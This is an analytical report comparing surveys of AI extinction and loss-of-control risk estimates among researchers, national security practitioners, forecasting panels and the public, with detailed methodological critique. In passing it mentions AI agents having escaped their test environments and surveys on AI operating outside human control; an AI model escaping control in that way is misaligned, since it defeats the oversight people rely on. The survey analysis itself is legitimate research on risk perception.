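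The hundred supporters come from legislatures with well over 1,500 members, and they are the ones who answered an email, sat through a briefing and agreed to sign. Their number depends partly on how many emails ControlAI sent, though it is impressive for a group that started without a single parliamentary contact. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes what followed, including two debates in the House of Lords on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs also proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would require the government to consider superintelligent AI as a possible cause of a national security emergency. ControlAI advised on the amendment and says it would also let the government order British data centers to shut down in an AI emergency.

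Eleven of the 650 MPs co-sponsored it. The other 639 may have thought the danger remote, disliked the drafting, followed their party or never read it. In California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, suggested that most lawmakers were silent because they still had not heard about superintelligence and its dangers. He has an interest in saying so, since his organization works to inform them. If he is right, many legislators have no estimate of the risk, and a survey asking them about extinction would mostly collect numbers they made up on the spot.

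## Do policy elites give lower estimates than AI researchers?

Policy professionals have given lower estimates of extinction risk than AI researchers, but they were answering a narrower question. Most of the national security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey put the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct within 50 years below 1 percent. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave 5 percent, but for either extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The broader outcome and longer period could account for the whole difference. The two groups' estimates of mass death are similar. The practitioners' median estimate for loss of control, 33 percent, is far above typical researchers' estimates of existential risk, but no survey has asked researchers the same question.

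### The surveys side by side

The table combines AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the poll at the Summit on Existential Security, and the survey that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). It also includes two surveys of mixed groups. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy experts about once a month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarizes the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The other is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland.

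| Group | Date | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| AI safety specialists and others at the summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
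| National security practitioners | April–July 2026 | Extinction | 50 years | Majority below 1% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2050 | Median 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| National security practitioners | April–July 2026 | More than 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least 5% |
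| Delphi experts | September–November 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| National security practitioners | April–July 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33% |

No estimate from the practitioners matches one from the researchers on both outcome and deadline. The researchers and the summit attendees answered nearly the same question, but neither is a policy group. With some adjustment, the practitioners' answer on extinction can be compared with the researchers' 2023 answer, and the practitioners' answer on mass death with LEAP's figures for 2050. The Delphi figure can't be compared with the others because financial losses alone can meet its threshold. The estimate for loss of control has no counterpart.

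### Nested outcomes

Each larger death toll includes the smaller ones, and a tenth of humanity is over 800 million people. For the same cause and deadline, a consistent person's estimates must therefore satisfy

P(extinction) ≤ P(more than 10% of humanity dies) ≤ P(more than 10 million people die).

There is one exception. LEAP counts only deaths within a five-year period, so an extinction that took a century might not qualify.

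If everyone in a group is consistent, the group's median for a broad outcome will be at least as high as its median for a narrower outcome that the broad one includes. Medians from two different groups need not follow this order, and when they don't, the groups must disagree. Suppose that practitioners gave 3 percent to extinction, and researchers gave 2 percent to the death of 10 million people by the same date. The practitioners would have to be more worried about extinction, because the researchers' estimate for it could be no higher than 2 percent. In fact, the researchers gave the higher number, and their question covered more outcomes over a longer period, so the two groups may agree completely.

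LEAP shows that estimates of "AI catastrophe" depend heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, even within a single group. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date, the medians were 1 and 5 percent, depending on the speed of AI progress.

### Changing the deadline

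To convert an estimate to a different deadline, we need an assumption about when the danger will come. The simplest is that the risk is the same every year. If *p* is the probability over *T* years, the probability over *t* years is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*).

For example, an estimate of 5 percent by the end of 2100 covers 75 years from the start of 2026. The period to the end of 2050 is 25 years, so if the risk is the same each year, the equivalent estimate is 1 − 0.95^(25/75), or about 1.7 percent. This is roughly a third of the original estimate because the probabilities are small.

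The assumption fails if the danger depends on when AI gains particular abilities. Suppose two people both estimate a 5 percent risk by 2100. One might expect superintelligence in 2035 and think that humanity will either lose control of it within a few years or be safe from then on. That person would also give nearly 5 percent by 2050. The other might expect no dangerous system before 2060, and so would give almost zero by 2050.

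LEAP's experts estimated the risk by both 2050 and 2100, so we can compare their answers with the formula. If AI progress is rapid, their median is 10 percent by 2100. The formula converts this to 3.5 percent by 2050, while the experts gave 5 percent. If progress is slow, they gave 2 percent by 2100. The formula converts this to 0.7 percent by 2050, while the experts gave 1 percent. In both scenarios, they placed about half of the risk in the first third of the period. Their medians for rapid progress imply a yearly risk of about 0.2 percent until 2050 and about 0.1 percent afterward. A constant yearly risk is therefore a usable approximation for this group, but it somewhat underestimates the risk they expect by 2050.

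### How large is the gap on extinction?

The researchers' estimate was a 5 percent risk of extinction or disempowerment over 100 years. If the yearly risk is constant, that is about 2.5 percent over 50 years, the period the practitioners' estimate covers. The practitioners' median for extinction alone is below 1 percent. Including disempowerment would explain the remaining gap only if researchers thought extinction made up less than 40 percent of the combined risk.

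A researcher who expects AI systems to take control without killing everyone would put most of the risk on disempowerment, while one who thinks a hostile superintelligence would have no reason to keep people alive would put much more of it on extinction.

We can also set limits on the difference between the two groups without assuming a constant yearly risk or guessing how researchers would divide the risk between the two outcomes. A consistent researcher can't think extinction within 50 years more likely than extinction or disempowerment within 100, so the researchers' median for extinction within 50 years is at most 5 percent. The practitioners' median is between 0 and 1 percent. The researchers' median could therefore be up to 5 percentage points higher than the practitioners', or up to 1 point lower. Using the December 2024 median of 10 percent, which had no deadline, raises the upper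 limit to 10 points. The ratio of the researchers' median to the practitioners' has no upper limit, because "below 1 percent" could mean 0.9 percent or one in a million.

It seems most likely that policy elites give estimates a percentage point or two lower than researchers do, since the gap would disappear only if researchers attributed well over half of the risk to disempowerment. But this conclusion is weak, and the groups may not differ at all. The popular comparison of "5 percent" with "less than 1 percent" makes the difference look much better established than it is.

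### How large is the gap on mass death?

LEAP's ninth wave is a better match for IST's survey in timing. Both collected answers in the spring and early summer of 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so that news can't explain any difference between them. Two of the four people who wrote IST's report also work at the Forecasting Research Institute. However, LEAP's threshold for mass death is about 80 times as high as IST's.

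LEAP's estimates depend on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Combining these estimates into one requires a probability for each scenario. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the average expert in the panel's first wave gave slow progress a 28 percent chance and rapid progress 23 percent, which leaves 49 percent for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario lies between the other two, the overall chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity is between 2 and 4 percent by 2050, and between 4 and 8 percent by 2100.

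This calculation is rough because it combines medians with averages and uses scenario probabilities from summer 2025. Rapid progress may deserve more weight now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take human experts up to 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. But even if rapid progress were certain, LEAP's median would be only 5 percent by 2050.

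IST's median for more than 10 million deaths by 2050 is less certain. Forty percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent. If that share excludes undecided respondents, the median is below 5 percent. If it is a share of all 111 respondents, the median is probably at least 5 percent, because about 28 seem to have given no estimate, and 40 percent of 111 is 44 people, more than half of the remaining 83.

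Either way, these answers don't show whether practitioners are less worried than LEAP's experts, more worried, or about equally worried. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would count for IST but fall far short of LEAP's threshold. If practitioners mostly had disasters of that size in mind, they might consider the death of 800 million people much less likely than LEAP's experts do.

LEAP's experts disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

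LEAP's figures also provide a rough check on the extinction estimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated global risks from all causes. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 percent. Catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly as it does in LEAP. The extinction estimate was 30 percent of the catastrophe estimate for specialists and 11 percent for superforecasters.

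LEAP's overall estimate for 2076, halfway between its two dates, would be between 3 and 6 percent. Applying both ratios gives a 0.3 to 2 percent chance of extinction from AI within 50 years. This assumes that an AI catastrophe is about as likely to lead to extinction as catastrophes in general, which may be wrong because AI can plan. The range still includes estimates above and below 1 percent, so a panel with many computer scientists and industry staff might well have answered IST's extinction question much as the practitioners did.

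### The Delphi study's lower threshold

The Delphi experts gave a mean probability of 21.5 percent that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. LEAP's median estimates for 2030 were 0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress. The Delphi definition of catastrophe included far smaller disasters than LEAP's, so the gap between these estimates may overstate how much more worried the Delphi experts were.

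LEAP's threshold is more than 800 times higher than a million deaths, and the Delphi definition didn't require any deaths. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after finding that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even $100 billion is not far above the losses ordinary crime could cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert expects Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031, and sees a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion.

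The catastrophic category also had no upper limit. MIT FutureTech's severity scale puts a million deaths, the collapse of democracy worldwide and an "existential threat to humanity" in the same category. An expert could have answered 20 percent while thinking almost entirely of financial losses or almost entirely of human extinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported these results as a 20 percent risk that AI will acquire dangerous abilities or do harm on a scale that might cost millions of lives. That description mentions only the deaths, although experts could have given the same answer without expecting any.

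Other features of the study probably raised its figures. It reports means, which a few high answers can pull upward. Each person rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The researchers acknowledge that people may be especially concerned about the risks they study, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. The 24 probabilities can't be added, because one event could count under several risks.

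The panel for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* could have helped to compare professions. Its members came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. The paper mentions policymakers from national governments and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, but its main text does not compare government members with academics. The team has published its data, so someone could make that comparison if the files include members' employers.

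Such a comparison would still leave out most officials and most AI researchers. Delphi panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of IST's survey, also co-authored the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors sat on the panel. People who work on AI risk in government and in research often know each other and read the same reports, which may make their answers more alike than those of officials and AI researchers in general.

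### Asking several professions the same questions

LEAP comes closest to comparing policy elites with AI researchers. Its first three waves included 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Most of the policy experts worked at think tanks and research centers such as Brookings, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Others came from advocacy organizations, including the Future of Life Institute, which funded IST's survey. The policy experts count as policy elites in that they shape policy, but the panel did not set out to recruit legislators or senior officials.

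Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on 68 forecasts, such as how much of the country's electricity AI will use and how well it will do on difficult mathematics problems. Four professions make six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 32 of them, and chance alone would produce about 20. Because the same people answered all the questions, an excess of 12 is little evidence of a real difference, and Murphy and colleagues concluded that the professions expect largely similar futures.

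The groups were small enough that moderate differences could go unnoticed. With 119 policy experts and 76 computer scientists, a test of this kind would reliably detect a difference only if a randomly chosen member of one group gave a higher forecast than a randomly chosen member of the other at least about 60 percent of the time. Fifty percent would mean no difference. The panel may also attract unusual members of each profession. Of the experts who took part, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14 percent of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave the experts with these ties less weight, the overall results hardly changed.

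None of the 68 forecasts was about catastrophe. The ninth wave covered it, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary does not break down the answers by profession. The institute knows each member's profession, so it could show whether computer scientists and policy experts differ on mass death without surveying anyone again.

People who agree about AI progress may still disagree about its danger. The median date IST's practitioners gave for human-level AI was 2032, yet most of them put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. LEAP's demanding definition requires AI to outperform 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than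 five times the cost. The two dates are therefore not directly comparable, but they don't suggest that the practitioners expect slower progress than LEAP's experts.

### Is there a gap on loss of control?

The practitioners' estimate of a 33 percent chance of loss of control within ten years is the only policy estimate that looks higher than the researchers'. The closest question in the AI Impacts surveys was about humans being unable to control AI, but it covered only outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2023, 51 percent of researchers gave that at least a 10 percent chance, while 87 percent of practitioners in IST's survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to AI operating outside human control.

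We can't tell from these surveys which group is more worried about losing control, because the practitioners may have had either a permanent loss of control or a temporary escape in mind. If they meant a permanent loss, they are far more pessimistic than researchers, but if they counted temporary escapes, researchers might have given a higher figure for the same event.

The policy side of all these comparisons also rests largely on IST's convenience sample of 111 Americans. Choosing different people can change the result by far more than the gaps discussed here. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. A policy survey that recruited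 a few more people like either group could easily reverse a difference of one or two percentage points. There is no comparable estimate of any of these outcomes for officials who seldom deal with AI.

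## What does the public believe, and does talk of extinction change it?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, and people in Canada and western Europe give similar answers. But few name AI when asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, and few voters rank it among their most important issues. In experiments, warnings of extinction make people somewhat more concerned about it, at least for a short time. Politicians have reasons to take the public's fear seriously, but there is hardly any evidence that it has changed their own estimates of the risk.

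### Polls before and after the September warnings

From September 13 to 15, 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. Seventeen percent said it was almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Forty-eight percent thought AI was already good enough and wanted development paused to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue because of its possible benefits.

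Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate had made headlines days earlier. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei had responded to the warnings by calling for a slowdown. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

Many Americans had this fear well before the news that AI agents had escaped from their test environments. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in late October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it would probably become too advanced for humans to control. Many respondents also liked the technology. Fifty-eight percent had used a chatbot, and 85 percent of those users found chatbots helpful.

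It is harder to tell whether the September warnings increased the fear, because "somewhat likely" and "a significant risk" mean different things. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race grew during 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, repeated a question from March about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Fifty-three percent expected more harm, little changed from March. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life.

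Pollsters in other countries have found similar levels of concern. Public First put the Politico questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026). In Germany, the digital industry association Bitkom surveyed 1,006 people aged 16 and over (etailment's *KI-Sicherheit*, 2026). The polling company Russian Field surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online from November 3 to 6 (Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 2026).

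| Place and date | Answer | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| United States, September 2026 | The risk of AI destroying humanity is at least moderate | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| United States, September 2026 | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University |
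| US, UK, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, September 2026 | The risk of AI destroying humanity is at least moderate | 55–65%, depending on the country | irtafax |
| Germany, November 2026 | Fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity | 49% | etailment |
| Russia, November 2026 | Fears of AI escaping human control are justified | 59% | Komsomolskaya Pravda |

Americans differed mainly in being more likely to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the United States, 17 percent thought so, compared with an average of 12 percent across all six countries. If that average gives each country equal weight, the other five averaged about 11 percent. Support for a pause varied little, from 45 to 51 percent. None of these polls covers China, India or any other country in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

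It's tempting to conclude that the public is far more pessimistic than AI researchers, whose median estimate was 10 percent in December 2024. But a researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance could honestly call that a moderate risk, or even a significant one. The only answer that clearly implies a high probability is "almost certain". Suppose that this means at least 90 percent, and that 17 percent of researchers had answered that way. Since at least half of them gave 10 percent or more, their mean would have been at least

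0.17 × 90 + 0.33 × 10 = 18.6 percent,

even if everyone else had answered zero. Their actual mean was 18.3 percent. Near certainty must therefore be less common among those researchers than among the American public, and probably much less common, because the other half did not all answer zero. The comparison isn't perfect, since the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment and they answered almost two years earlier.

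Many Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The national security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology similarly put misuse by adversaries at the top of their list of threats.

Support for stopping AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. In an autumn poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development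 but not stop it.

### Agreeing, estimating and ranking

Most homeowners would agree that their house could burn down. If asked for the probability of that happening this year, they might say one in a thousand, and if asked what worries them most about the house, they might say the leaking roof. All three answers are sincere, but a newspaper could use the first to report that most homeowners fear fire and the third to report that almost none do.

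Polls about AI have the same problem. It is especially easy to agree that a risk exists. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organization, asked 1,007 likely voters whether the risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should ensure it is addressed. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 84 percent agreed. Respondents had to accept or reject both claims together, and they could agree without giving anything up.

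Far fewer people call extinction from AI likely when the question sets a deadline. In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the results to represent the population. An estimated 9 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 percent within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". In a YouGov poll shortly beforehand that set no deadline, 44 percent called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. Some of them may have been thinking of the very distant future.

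Rethink Priorities also asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4 percent chose AI, while 42 percent chose nuclear war. Climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic also ranked above AI, though only 8 percent chose a pandemic.

The 22 percent and the 4 percent are consistent, because a ranking shows which threat people think is bigger but not how big they think either one is. A person who gave nuclear war a 30 percent chance of ending humanity and AI a 20 percent chance would choose nuclear war, and so would a person who gave them chances of one in a million and one in two million.

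YouGov asked a similar question in August 2025 but let people choose up to three causes (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Of 1,128 American adults, 16 percent chose robots or AI, 22 percent chose a meteor or asteroid, and 55 percent chose nuclear war. AI's share was four times as high as in 2023, but respondents could choose only one cause then, so it's unclear how much of the increase reflects a change in opinion.

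Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that they think it's probable, that it would be terrible, or that they worry about it. It therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and an estimated 72 percent worried only a little or not at all. Worry was more closely related to expecting AI to do net harm than to expecting extinction.

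This may explain why polls disagree about which age groups worry more about extinction from AI. Older people are usually more worried about AI. In Bitkom's poll, 61 percent of Germans aged 65 and over feared that it could wipe out humanity, compared with 34 percent of those under 30, and the Russian poll found a similar but smaller difference. Yet in YouGov's 2025 poll, 21 percent of Americans under 30 named AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11 percent of those 65 and over. Rethink Priorities had also found that older Americans considered extinction from AI less likely, although the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause. Perhaps many older Americans distrust AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, while younger ones find extinction easier to imagine but are less bothered by AI as it is now.

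We learn the most about politics from voters' priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, for the magazine The Argument. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue.

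These figures imply that about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and treated AI as a top issue. Roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Even this small difference may not be real, because the published percentages are rounded. If people who expected extinction generally made AI a top issue, the difference would be far larger.

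Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some voters may also think that voting can't prevent extinction, or may have answered "likely" without much thought. The pattern is similar but milder among AI researchers, few of whom name existential risk as their greatest worry.

### What do warnings change?

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about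 catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

This is strong evidence that people can worry about both extinction and present harms. But people answering a questionnaire don't have to choose between problems the way a parliament does when it decides which bill to debate first. Talk of extinction could still take up time and attention that lawmakers or journalists would otherwise give to present harms, and an experiment on individual readers wouldn't detect that.

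A longer and more personal warning had a moderate effect on a Harvard audience in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

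The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the effect look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from one range to another.

The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed their minds the most. Nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

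The study had no control group, so we don't know how many people would have changed their answers without the talk, or after an equally good talk by a sceptic. The audience was also unusual. About 180 people attended the event, which was about a book predicting human extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent, ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found the argument unconvincing, the results exclude people it failed to persuade. The second survey came right after the event, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The study is good evidence that an hour of argument can move interested newcomers a little, but it doesn't show whether they still held the new view a month later.

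*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners who want people to act, and not just become more concerned, should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. It gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

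To test their advice, they asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 short messages, three for each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the best and worst in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

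The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they would act on them by, for example, signing a petition or calling a representative. Because the scores are relative, an appeal about extinction could have persuaded many people and still finished last. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a subject. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one odd message about an AI therapist, and better-written messages might have raised extinction's score too. The result still deserves some weight because extinction did poorly across such different groups.

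A British poll suggests that people don't simply dismiss warnings of extinction. After Hubinger's statement, the polling firm Opinium asked British adults about their use of AI. Almost one in four said that warnings about the threat to humanity had led them to use it less or stop, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. These are self-reports, and usage records might differ. But if even half of them described their behavior accurately, several million people changed a habit, which is more than one would expect if warnings of death only made people defensive.

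### Does public fear move policymakers?

A legislator might support a law on AI safety because voters demand it, or because she has come to think extinction is more likely. Her vote would be the same in both cases, but only the change in her own beliefs would narrow a disagreement between policymakers and AI researchers about the risk.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates had clear reasons to respond to public concern about AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from late February to early March, 57 percent thought the costs of AI outweigh its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite (Washington Times, 2026). Voters trusted neither party to deal with the problems AI will create. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74 percent of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had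 already said, during the 2024 race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, that concern about AI was bipartisan and that either party could gain by convincing the public it had the right approach.

Regulation was the safest promise for a candidate to make. In the June poll, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21 percent, and preferred such a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent. A candidate could therefore please most voters in both parties by promising strict rules, without mentioning extinction.

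The pressure was widespread but weak, since only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions, and they point to the AI industry's spending on American elections. Public attention could change suddenly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little idea of how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened. An AI disaster might similarly lead people who are vaguely worried about AI to base their votes on it.

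Political leaders responded to the concern very differently. Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Trump dismissed the warnings and, on September 19, announced plans for an "artificial intelligence force". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models. Trump's own voters were divided, with 44 percent wanting a pause and 40 percent wanting development to continue. Nearly half of them thought the United States must not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead is risky. About half the public wanted a pause on both sides of the Atlantic, so public opinion can't be the main reason the leaders differed.

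The best survey of officials' own estimates ended on July 15, two months before the Politico poll. Public fear alone probably has little effect on those estimates. A national security official who learns that 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk has learned something about voters, most of whom know less about AI than the official does. Public concern is more likely to affect officials' estimates indirectly, for example by leading a senator to request a briefing that then changes the senator's mind.

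Even if officials' estimates rose along with public fear, one would not necessarily have caused the other. Local officials became much more supportive of regulation after ChatGPT's release, but they had seen the same news as everyone else. Officials and the public also learned of the agents' escapes and the warnings from laboratory staff in 2026 at the same time. Electoral pressure should mainly affect what politicians say in public shortly before an election, while a real change of mind should also appear in anonymous answers and among officials who never face voters.

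## How far do the numbers depend on the wording of the question and on who answers?

The numbers depend heavily on the wording of the question and on who answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' mean estimate of the probability of outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 9 to 19 percent, depending on the wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format in a survey of college graduates, the graduates' median estimate for extinction from AI fell from 2 percent to one in 30 million. The effect of who answers is harder to measure, because nobody knows what the people who did not respond would have said. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on such numbers at all.

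### Four versions of the extinction question

Each respondent divided 100 percent among five kinds of long-run outcome from machines that outperform people at every task, and also answered one of three direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
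| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad (for example, extinction), assuming the machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

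Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could end humanity, so the second outcome can't be more probable than the first. Yet the researchers who got the narrower question gave higher answers. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points. The two sets of answers have standard deviations of 23 and 26 points, so the standard error of the difference is

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The smaller 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction, with means of 15.7 and 20.5 percent.

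No researcher saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But people often judge a specific scenario more probable than a more general one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to picture. Some respondents may also have read the question as taking the loss of control for granted. The medians overstate the effect. The share of researchers who answered 10 percent or more rose only from 47 to 51 percent, but that was enough to double the median.

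Adding a deadline of 100 years made little difference. The mean was 1.8 percentage points lower than without one, which could easily be chance. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or many of them may have paid little attention to the deadline. If they paid it little attention, they might also have answered 5 percent for the next 50 years, so converting their 100-year estimate to a shorter period would produce a lower figure than they would have given.

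The question about the five outcomes produced by far the lowest mean, although one might expect the highest because it assumed that extremely capable machines would exist and "extremely bad" could cover disasters other than extinction. Almost the same people answered this question and the direct ones, so a difference in opinions can't explain the low mean, but the format probably can. To give extinction 20 percent, a respondent had to take those 20 points from four other outcomes listed on the same page. The four versions gave similar medians, as AI Impacts says, but the highest mean was more than twice the lowest.

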